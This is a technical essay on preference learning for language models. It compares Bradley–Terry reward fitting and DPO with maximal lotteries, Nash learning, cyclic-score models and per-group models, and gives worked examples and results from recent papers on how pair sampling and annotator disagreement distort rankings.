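Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats

$$r(y) = \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

as the score of a response and minimizes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. If the language model can give every response any probability, these scores are as free as those on a leaderboard, so the minimum is the same projection. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this substitution to show that DPO and the two-step method produce the same language model even when annotators disagree. In the running example, one round of DPO with $\tau = 0.5$ would also give B 61% of the time, and a different mix of pairs would also put A first.

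Real language models cannot adjust every probability separately, which creates a second source of misfit. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO projects the true rewards onto the scores the language model can express, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. They assume that all annotators follow a single Bradley–Terry model, so the misfit they describe does not come from disagreement between annotators.

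Their example has three responses, here labeled D, E and F, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives D, E and F probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Making D more likely than F requires a positive $\theta$, which also makes E less likely than F, even though E has the highest reward.

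How often annotators compare each pair determines which way $\theta$ moves. If they mostly compare D with E, training correctly favors E. If they compare D with F more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs, training favors D. When that ratio is 10 and $\tau = 1$, the trained model gives D 47% of the time and E 21%, and its average reward falls from 2 to 1.90. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not correct this.

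As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable offset to each response's score during training. A penalty keeps the offsets close to changes in reward that would not alter the ideal language model near the starting point. The offsets can then absorb the part of the reward that the language model cannot express. In one test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, was 25% before training, 27% after ordinary DPO and 39% after training with the offsets. Both methods used the same data, with the same pair counts, so the test doesn't show whether the offsets made training less sensitive to those counts. The theory also doesn't cover annotators who disagree.

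IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but still depends on the sampled opponents. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which IPO fails to rank the Condorcet winner first. Even when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the sampling distribution affects how far apart IPO places the responses.

The opponents a response is compared with can also determine whether a single DPO training step makes it more or less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares a response's true win rate against its opponents in the data with the rate that the language model currently implies. In this analysis, the step raises the response's probability if the true rate is higher than the implied rate and lowers it if the true rate is lower. If a response was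 never compared with another, the loss does not constrain its probability relative to the responses that were.

In a real network, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became more likely, even though it was not in the training data.

### Scores that describe two generators

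A dataset can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still contain no information about anyone's preferences. Suppose a developer draws one response from a strong language model and one from a weak one, then labels the strong model's response as preferred without asking annotators. Pukdee and colleagues' result on separate generators implies that the fitted score of a response $y$ is $\ln\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the strong and weak models' response probabilities.

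For example, suppose both models give one of three answers to a factual question.

| Answer | Strong model | Weak model | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with bullet points | 57% | 19% | 1.10 |
| Correct, in plain prose | 38% | 76% | −0.69 |
| Wrong | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The wrong answer scores higher than the correct answer written in plain prose, because the two models make the mistake equally often but the weak model writes more plain prose. The fit predicts that two thirds of annotators would prefer the wrong answer, though no one has judged either answer. Because the log-odds are exactly additive, tests of fit would show no problem, and reweighting the pairs would not change the scores.

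Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, some pair of generators would produce the same preference probabilities. A good fit therefore cannot show whether the labels came from people or from the way the developer built the dataset.

If the weak model is the reference and $\tau = 1$, training on these scores reproduces the strong model exactly, because multiplying $p_-$ by $p_+/p_-$ gives $p_+$. This may be all the developer wants. With a weaker penalty, training overshoots the strong model. At $\tau = 0.5$, the trained model uses bullet points 88% of the time, compared with the strong model's 57%. Training also lowers the share of wrong answers from 5% to about 3%, and of correct answers in plain prose from 76% to 10%.

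### Shared features can reverse a unanimous preference

If each response has its own free score and each annotator has a consistent ranking, product sampling always ranks $i$ above $j$ when everyone prefers $i$ to $j$. Anyone who prefers $j$ to a third response also prefers $i$ to it, so $i$ does at least as well as $j$ against every other response. It also wins their direct comparison, so it has the higher Borda score.

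A reward model loses this guarantee because its scores depend on shared parameters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains Ge and colleagues' proof for scores that are weighted sums of features, using an example with only two features. We can call them length and clarity, both measured relative to the shortest response.

| Response | Length | Clarity |
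|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of annotators value length and clarity equally, while the other 40% want short responses and don't care about clarity. The first group ranks the long response first, the medium one second and the short one last. The second group ranks them in the opposite order, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The fit spaces the three scores evenly, 0.27 apart, and the only feature weights that produce this spacing are 0.27 for length and 0 for clarity.

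We now add a copy of each response, but make the copy of the short one 0.01 shorter and 0.02 clearer. Both groups prefer the altered copy to the original, the first because it gains more in clarity than it loses in length, and the second because it is shorter. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted weights are about 0.26 for length and 0.02 for clarity, so the altered copy scores slightly below the original.

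The unanimous comparison has little influence because the two responses are almost the same. A larger weight on clarity would help with this pair, but it would cause fifty times as much change in the predictions for pairs that differ by a full unit of clarity. The outcome again depends on how often each pair is compared. The fit would order the two short responses correctly only if annotators compared them more than about four times as often as each of the other pairs.

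The reversal between the two short responses is only about 0.002. But a reward model also scores responses that annotators never compared. Both groups would prefer a response 1 unit shorter and 2 units clearer than the short one, but the model would score it 0.21 lower.

More flexible reward models do not remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or when it is computed by a neural network with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their examples use more responses as the reward model becomes more flexible, because a model that is flexible enough for a given set of responses can score each one freely. The results do not show how common these failures are.

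When scores are weighted sums of features, changing the data can restore unanimity. Each comparison has a vector of feature differences, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fit respects unanimous preferences if these vectors all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. The result also holds for responses outside the dataset if each annotator's preferences also follow a weighted sum of the features and at least two annotators weight them differently. A developer can easily rescale the vectors to equal length, and in the example this alone puts the two short responses in the right order. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Even with such data, the fit can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

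The choice of features also affects which disagreements the reward model can represent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the misfit into two parts. The first arises when the features merge different responses by giving them the same description, so they must get the same score. The second arises when no single set of scores can match the preferences, even after this merging. Richer features merge fewer responses, which shrinks the first part but may enlarge the second by exposing preference cycles that merging had hidden.

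In their example, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 2/3. The best fit predicts 50% for every pair, whether the features separate all three responses or merge two of them. Merging two removes the cycle from the reward model's inputs, but the total misfit stays the same because it now comes from the features' failure to distinguish those two responses instead of from the cycle.

Dong and colleagues found that on real preference data the total misfit was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The division into two parts can't by itself explain why misfit rose with more features, because a reward model that can ignore the extra features can always fit as well as it did without them. The increase is more likely due to limited data or imperfect training.

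### How much average utility training can lose

A reversed order may matter little if people value the two responses almost equally. Gölz and colleagues therefore measure the loss in utility. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that the person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big).$$

A higher $\beta$ means that people more reliably choose the response they value more. If someone chooses the best possible response over the worst one 99% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6. The **distortion** of a training method is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 3 means that some population could have had three times the average utility that the method gives it.

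Their bounds assume unlimited comparisons. The table compares the Bradley–Terry approach, which includes DPO, with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to do well in comparisons against other language models instead of fitting scores.

| Setting | Bradley–Terry route | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, no limit on drift from the reference | between about $\beta$ and order $\beta^2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
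| Independent draws, limited drift | can grow exponentially in $\beta$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Correlated draws | unbounded | about $\beta/2$ |

At $\beta = 4.6$, the bound for Nash learning is about 2.3, and the upper bound for the Bradley–Terry route with independent draws and no limit on drift is about 5.5.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee better than about $\beta/2$, because pooled votes don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose a small minority values one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else slightly prefers the others to it. With the right group sizes, every pair splits evenly, so the votes don't distinguish the responses. Yet at $\beta = 4.6$ the minority's favorite has more than twice the average utility of any other response.

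Limiting drift makes the Bradley–Terry route worse when the compared pairs come from a different distribution than the reference. Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, and $\beta = 4.6$. For 95% of people, the responses have utilities 0.22, 0 and 1. For the other 5%, the utilities are 0, 1 and 0. About 70% of people prefer a to b, and a's average utility is four times b's. But b does slightly better than a against c, because the 5% almost always choose b over c. If c makes up more than 96% of the responses drawn for comparison, b gets a higher score than a.

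This matters only when the language model cannot switch to c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. If the reference almost never gives c, the limit on drift prevents that switch, and training moves probability from a to b. The loss grows quickly with $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, a similar example with a minority of 0.02% gives a ratio of 500. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference, as they do in the first round of the running example.

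Correlated pairs are more damaging because small majorities can add up along a chain, as they did in Tang and colleagues' example with five players. Gölz and colleagues start with a response that three equal groups all value at 1/3. In the next response, the group that values the current one most drops to zero utility, and the other two groups each gain less than half of what that group lost. Two of the three groups gain, so a narrow majority prefers the new response, but average utility falls. They then repeat the step.

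With $\beta = 5$, between 51% and 55% of people prefer each new response to the one before it. After nine steps, average utility has fallen from 0.33 to 0.17. If annotators compare only neighbors in the chain, the fit adds up the nine small advantages and scores the tenth response 0.77 above the first. It therefore predicts that 68% of people prefer the tenth to the first, but only 33% do. A longer chain can bring the utility of the top-scoring response arbitrarily close to zero, so the distortion has no upper limit. The same result holds if annotators also compare all the remaining pairs, provided those comparisons are rare enough.

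All these bounds take average utility as the goal, which requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. They are also worst cases over possible populations, so a typical dataset could lose far less, and the chain's loss becomes large only with many responses in a particular arrangement. Gölz and colleagues still raise the concern for Chatbot Arena, whose pairs are correlated, so the bound for independent draws does not apply to its leaderboard.

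### Evidence from trained models

Experiments on trained language models rarely isolate the effect of the pair weights. Chen and colleagues cite several groups who found that training on responses newly sampled from the current model works better than training on a fixed dataset, and Kim and colleagues report experiments that also favor it. But new responses usually differ from old ones in quality as well as in how often each pair appears, so either difference could explain an improvement.

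Procaccia and colleagues came closer to a direct test in their experiment with near-copied descriptions of Paris, because they kept the simulated annotators the same, but they did not train a language model on the scores. A direct test would keep the responses and annotators fixed, vary only how often each pair appears in the training data, and measure how often the trained language models give each response.

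## When to use something other than one score per candidate

Choosing better weights, discounting duplicates and collecting missing votes all keep one score per candidate. The following alternatives are a bigger step because they give up the single score. Estimating each pair separately removes the requirement that log-odds add up, meaning that the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Adding a cyclic term to the model also relaxes this requirement, but only in a limited number of ways. A lottery gives each candidate a probability of being chosen, so the output need not be a ranking. Modeling several annotator groups avoids pooling people who disagree.

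### Estimating each pair separately

A pairwise preference model takes two candidates and estimates $p_{ij}$ directly. On a leaderboard, it can simply be the observed share of votes for each pair. For responses, it is usually a network that reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs a probability.

With enough data and a flexible model, the sampling weights no longer affect the estimates, because each pair has its own estimate and fitting one pair does not add error to another. For the 100 annotators, the estimates approach 55%, 60% and 90% under any mix of comparisons that keeps including all three pairs. Munos and colleagues add that developers can therefore keep a preference model and extend it with new data as the language model changes, while a reward model has to be relearned.

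They also acknowledge that the weights still matter with finite data or an approximate model. If a leaderboard has ten votes per pair, the estimated win rate for an evenly matched pair has a standard error of 16 percentage points. A network too small to represent every preference fits some pairs less accurately in order to fit others better, as a reward model does, and it can only extrapolate to pairs that nobody compared. Using the model also requires more computation. Comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 evaluations, while scoring each response separately takes 64. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, call this quadratic growth prohibitive.

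Even with perfect estimates of the pairwise win probabilities, someone still needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Averaging each candidate's win probabilities gives its Borda score, but that score depends on which opponents are included in the average.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery doesn't need a fixed distribution of opponents. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and to Fishburn, who proposed it independently in 1984. Let $m_{ij} = p_{ij} - p_{ji}$ be the majority margin of $i$ over $j$, and let a lottery choose candidate $i$ with probability $x_i$. The lottery is maximal if

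$$\sum_i x_i\,m_{ij} \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } j.$$

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over candidates such that a candidate drawn from it wins at least half the time on average against any opponent, and so against any other lottery. At least one maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming can find one efficiently.

In the running example, A has a margin of 0.10 over B and 0.20 over C, so it would beat any lottery that sometimes chose B or C. Choosing A with certainty is therefore the only maximal lottery. A Condorcet winner always gets all the probability. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that preferences without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle, but that a cycle can also exist when there is a winner. In that case, the cycle does not change the maximal lottery.

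In the cycle of three 60% majorities, the maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability of one third. Against any opponent, the lottery is equally likely to draw the candidate that beats that opponent and the candidate that loses to it. In both examples, the maximal lottery is the same for all sampling weights as long as annotators compare every pair, whereas Bradley–Terry can produce any of the six rankings of the cycle, depending on the weights.

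In a maximal lottery, exact copies of a candidate split the probability it would have alone, and the other candidates' probabilities don't change. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, extend this guarantee to variants that do no better than the original against any opponent, so a developer can't hurt a rival by adding many weaker versions of a model to a leaderboard.

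The drawback of maximal lotteries is that the outcome may be random. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) shows that no rule without randomness can both ignore exact clones and satisfy population consistency, which requires that an outcome chosen by two separate groups of voters also be chosen when the groups merge. Within the class of rules it studies, only maximal lotteries meet both conditions and respect Condorcet winners.

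### Where lotteries are fragile

Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can still change the lottery, however close the copy is. For example, suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer A to B, so the lottery always chooses A. If someone adds a copy of B with one typo corrected, and 50.1% prefer the copy to each of the others, the lottery always chooses the copy instead. The smaller the improvement, the closer A and B must have been to a tie for this to happen. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) finds that two other voting rules, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, handle perfect clones well but generally lose their guarantees for near-clones, although they often still handle near-clones well on real data.

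The same sensitivity to near-ties makes the lottery vulnerable to noise. If 55% of the population prefers A to B, a sample of 100 votes will favour B about 13% of the time, and the lottery then gives B all the probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to this all-or-nothing outcome even without noise, because a group with 50.1% of the population always gets its favourite and the other 49.9% never do.

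Maximal lotteries also fail monotonicity, which the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 60% support. If support for A over B rises to 80%, A's probability falls from one third to one fifth and C's rises to three fifths. C gains because B, the only candidate that beats C, is now a much riskier choice.

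The output also identifies only a top tier rather than a full ranking. This tier consists of the candidates with positive probability in some maximal lottery. In the running example, it contains only A, so B and C are left unordered.

When some pairs are never compared, the result again depends on which pairs were chosen. Khalaf and colleagues set the margin of a never-compared pair to zero. In Tang and colleagues' chain of five players, players 1 and 3 never meet, and neither has a losing record against anyone they play. Choosing either one with certainty is therefore maximal under this convention, even though player 1 would beat player 3 in 99% of games.

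A lottery that doesn't depend on how often each pair is compared may still depend on who does the comparing. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users, in which every majority within a group is 80%. Most English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Most Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which completes a cycle. If 49% of users speak English, the lottery splits its probability almost evenly between models 1 and 3, but at 51% it always chooses model 1.

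On LMArena votes, the maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When the votes were divided into four groups by prompt language, the lottery with the best worst-case win rate across the groups spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Using the worst case protects small groups, but it requires someone to choose how to group the votes.

### Nash learning from human feedback

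Nash learning applies the maximal-lottery rule to a language model, which already produces random responses. Developers first train a pairwise preference model, then look for the language model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For a fixed set of responses and no penalty on drift, the solution is the maximal lottery. It is also the method with the better worst-case guarantee on average utility.

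A language model has too many possible responses to list in a linear program, so Munos and colleagues train the model against an opponent instead. At each step, the model and the opponent each write a response, and the reward is the preference model's probability that the model's response is preferred. The opponent is a mixture of the current model and the starting one. They prove that an idealized version of this procedure converges to the solution of the problem with an added penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty pulls the solution toward the starting model, so a Condorcet winner no longer gets all the probability.

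In an experiment on text summaries, one Nash-trained model beat a conventionally trained one in 60% of comparisons, with another language model as the judge. The researchers caution that the two methods used different learned models of preference, which makes a fair comparison difficult, and say they did not aim to show that either method is better.

### Scores plus a cyclic part

A less drastic change keeps the scores and adds a term for cycles. Huang and colleagues model the log-odds of a pair as

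$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} = r_i - r_j + v_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

where each candidate has a score $r_i$ and a vector $v_i$, and $W$ is a matrix with $W^{\top} = -W$, so that swapping the candidates reverses the sign. In the simplest case the vectors are points on a circle, and the extra term favours each candidate over those up to half a turn ahead of it. For the 100 annotators, the scores can be the equal-weight least-squares ones, 0.20 for A, 0.67 for B and −0.87 for C. Three evenly spaced points then add 0.66 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, and the sum reproduces all three preference probabilities.

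Vectors alone cannot always represent a candidate that beats everyone. On a circle, a candidate beats only the opponents within the half-turn ahead of it, but opponents that form a cycle must extend all the way around. Huang and colleagues prove that longer vectors can represent some of these cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle to which no dominant candidate can be added. Adding a score to the vectors solves this. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, their combined model improved on the baselines by a modest 1.23% when built on a small language model, Gemma-2B-it.

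In such a model, the data alone don't determine which part of a preference belongs to the scores, because vectors bunched together on a short arc can imitate score differences. The usual convention is to make the cyclic part average to zero over opponents, which requires a distribution of opponents. In the running example, B scores higher than A if the three candidates count equally, but A scores higher if C makes up less than about 10% of opponents. The model's predictions are the same either way. Ranking by the scores alone therefore brings back the problem that the extra term was meant to solve.

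*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) works out how much data this kind of model needs. Lee and Chen fit the whole matrix of log-odds by maximum likelihood, with a limit on the sum of its singular values. This limit favours matrices that a few numbers per candidate can describe, without fixing how many. For $n$ candidates, their theory assumes that every pair is roughly equally likely to be compared, and that each candidate is compared with at least on the order of $\ln n$ others. The mean squared error of the estimated probabilities then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of opponents per candidate, so halving it takes four times as many opponents. Lee and Chen also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

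They tested the model on professional StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players choose among many types of unit, and on men's tennis.

| Data | Players | Pairs that met | Accuracy, intransitive model | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

The richer model did better than one score per candidate in the game with competing strategies and slightly worse in the game without them. In StarCraft, 70% of player triplets violated stochastic transitivity, but this figure comes from fitted probabilities, so estimation noise may account for some of the violations.

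Lee and Chen point out that such a model does not define an overall ranking. They suggest ranking candidates by their average strength within a chosen set, which is a Borda score with opponents drawn from that set.

### Models with several annotator groups

If the model fits poorly because people disagree, another option is to give each group its own scores and estimate the group sizes. This is easy when the groups are known, since one can fit the votes separately by language or type of prompt, but much harder when the groups are unknown.

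Pooled pairwise votes usually can't reveal the groups. Compare the 100 annotators with a different population.

| Ranking, best first | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45 |
| B, A, C | 15 |
| B, C, A | 30 |
| C, A, B | 10 |

The preference probabilities are again 55%, 60% and 90%, but 45 people rank A first instead of 55, and 10 rank C first instead of none. No amount of pooled data could distinguish these populations. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of group sizes that the pairwise data allow. Here, 45–55% of annotators could rank A first, 35–45% could rank B first, and up to 10% could rank C first. Their method then gives each group's favourite a probability at least roughly proportional to the group's size.

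Linking votes from the same person helps identify annotator types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, states that this requires rankings of three or more responses, which seems too strong as a general rule. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild structural conditions. The earlier result on five or more candidates requires no linked votes, because it assumes exactly two groups that each fit the Bradley–Terry model. Weaker assumptions about the groups require more information from each person. Chatbot Arena's early data averaged about 2.7 votes per user, so existing datasets may already contain links that nobody uses.

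A developer with several reward models still has to combine them. Halpern and colleagues list several options, including showing users multiple answers, letting them choose a perspective, and sampling from the mixture. A public leaderboard could simply publish one ranking per group.

### The case for single scores

The alternatives estimate more numbers, and each extra number adds error. Tang and colleagues compared Elo, which fits Bradley–Terry scores one game at a time, with a vector model that has eight numbers per player and a pairwise model that uses each pair's past results, smoothed toward 50%. Each model predicted every game from the games before it. The table gives the average loss per game. Guessing 50% every time would give a loss of 0.693.

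| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Vector model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

When most pairs of players have never met, the pairwise model usually has no past results to use and does little better than guessing, while Elo can still use each player's results against other opponents. On Hearthstone, with 27 types of card deck and thousands of games for each, the pairwise and vector models did best. In online chess and Go, the vector model slightly beat Elo, but TrueSkill, which also gives each player one rating, beat both.

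The StarCraft results seem to conflict with Lee and Chen's, but the studies used different methods. Lee and Chen used far fewer players and a single version of the game, and they tuned their model's complexity on separate data. Tang and colleagues' vector model also had to learn as results came in, with a loss function that doesn't guarantee the best solution.

Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the loss into misfit, which remains even with the best possible parameters, and the extra loss from not having learned those parameters yet. Richer models reduce the misfit but take longer to learn. When they kept only players with at least 5,000 games in Go, or 10,000 in a mix of chess variants, the vector model finished with a lower loss than Elo. Chatbot Arena has plenty of votes per language model, but the best vector model fits those votes barely better than the best set of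 scores, so switching to a vector model would gain almost nothing.

Estimating every pair separately predicts future votes better than one score per candidate only if the misfit exceeds roughly $K/(2N)$ nats per vote, where $N$ is the number of votes and $K$ is the number of independent loops in the comparison graph. Separate estimates add $K$ fitted numbers, and each adds about $1/(2N)$ nats to the expected loss on a future vote. For 100 models with every pair compared, $K$ is 4,851, so a misfit of 0.001 nats per vote would justify separate estimates only above 2.4 million votes. For the 100 annotators, with one loop and a misfit of 0.039, a few dozen votes are enough. In terms of the fit statistic $G^2$, the condition is approximately $G^2 > 2K$.

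A method that predicts preferences well can still rank candidates badly, though. In the running example with equal weights, forcing A and B to tie instead of putting B first raises the loss by less than 1%, so two methods with almost equal losses can put different candidates first. The loss also covers only the pairs that people compared. In the chain of five players, the scores fit those comparisons perfectly but still reverse the order of two players.

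Tang and colleagues found that methods with better predictions also correctly identified the preferred candidate in more pairs, but their simulations drew pairs uniformly and tested the methods on all pairs. Predicting a leaderboard's own votes is an easier test, because those votes come from the same uneven mix of pairs that produced the scores.

### Deciding what to fit

The choice depends first on what the output is for.

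| Purpose | Reasonable choice | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict more votes from the same mix of pairs | Single scores, or a richer model if $G^2 > 2K$ | A connected comparison graph |
| Publish a full ranking | Single scores with weights fixed in advance | Votes on every pair that the weights include |
| Pick one candidate or a top tier | Majorities between the leaders, with a maximal lottery if they form a cycle | Enough votes to settle each of those majorities |
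| Train a language model where cycles are common | A pairwise preference model with Nash learning | Comparisons that cover the responses it will produce |
| Describe disagreement | Separate scores for each group | Known groups, or several votes linked to each person |

The next consideration is how many votes each pair has. Distinguishing a 55% majority from a tie at two standard errors takes about 400 votes on that pair, and a 52% majority takes 2,500. Few leaderboards have that many votes on every pair, but confirming that one of 100 models is the Condorcet winner requires good data only on that model's 99 pairs, not on all 4,950. If most pairs have only a handful of votes, the only realistic options are single scores or a low-rank model, and the low-rank model is worth using only if it predicts held-out votes better than single scores do.

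The last check is whether the order changes when the compared pairs are reweighted. Suppose users have compared every pair and one candidate stays first under every set of weights. Its direct log-odds against each rival must be positive, so it is also the Condorcet winner, and a more complicated method, such as a maximal lottery, would choose it too. If the order of the leaders depends on the weights, their head-to-head results belong beside the scores. When those results are too close to call, more votes on those few pairs will help more than a new model.
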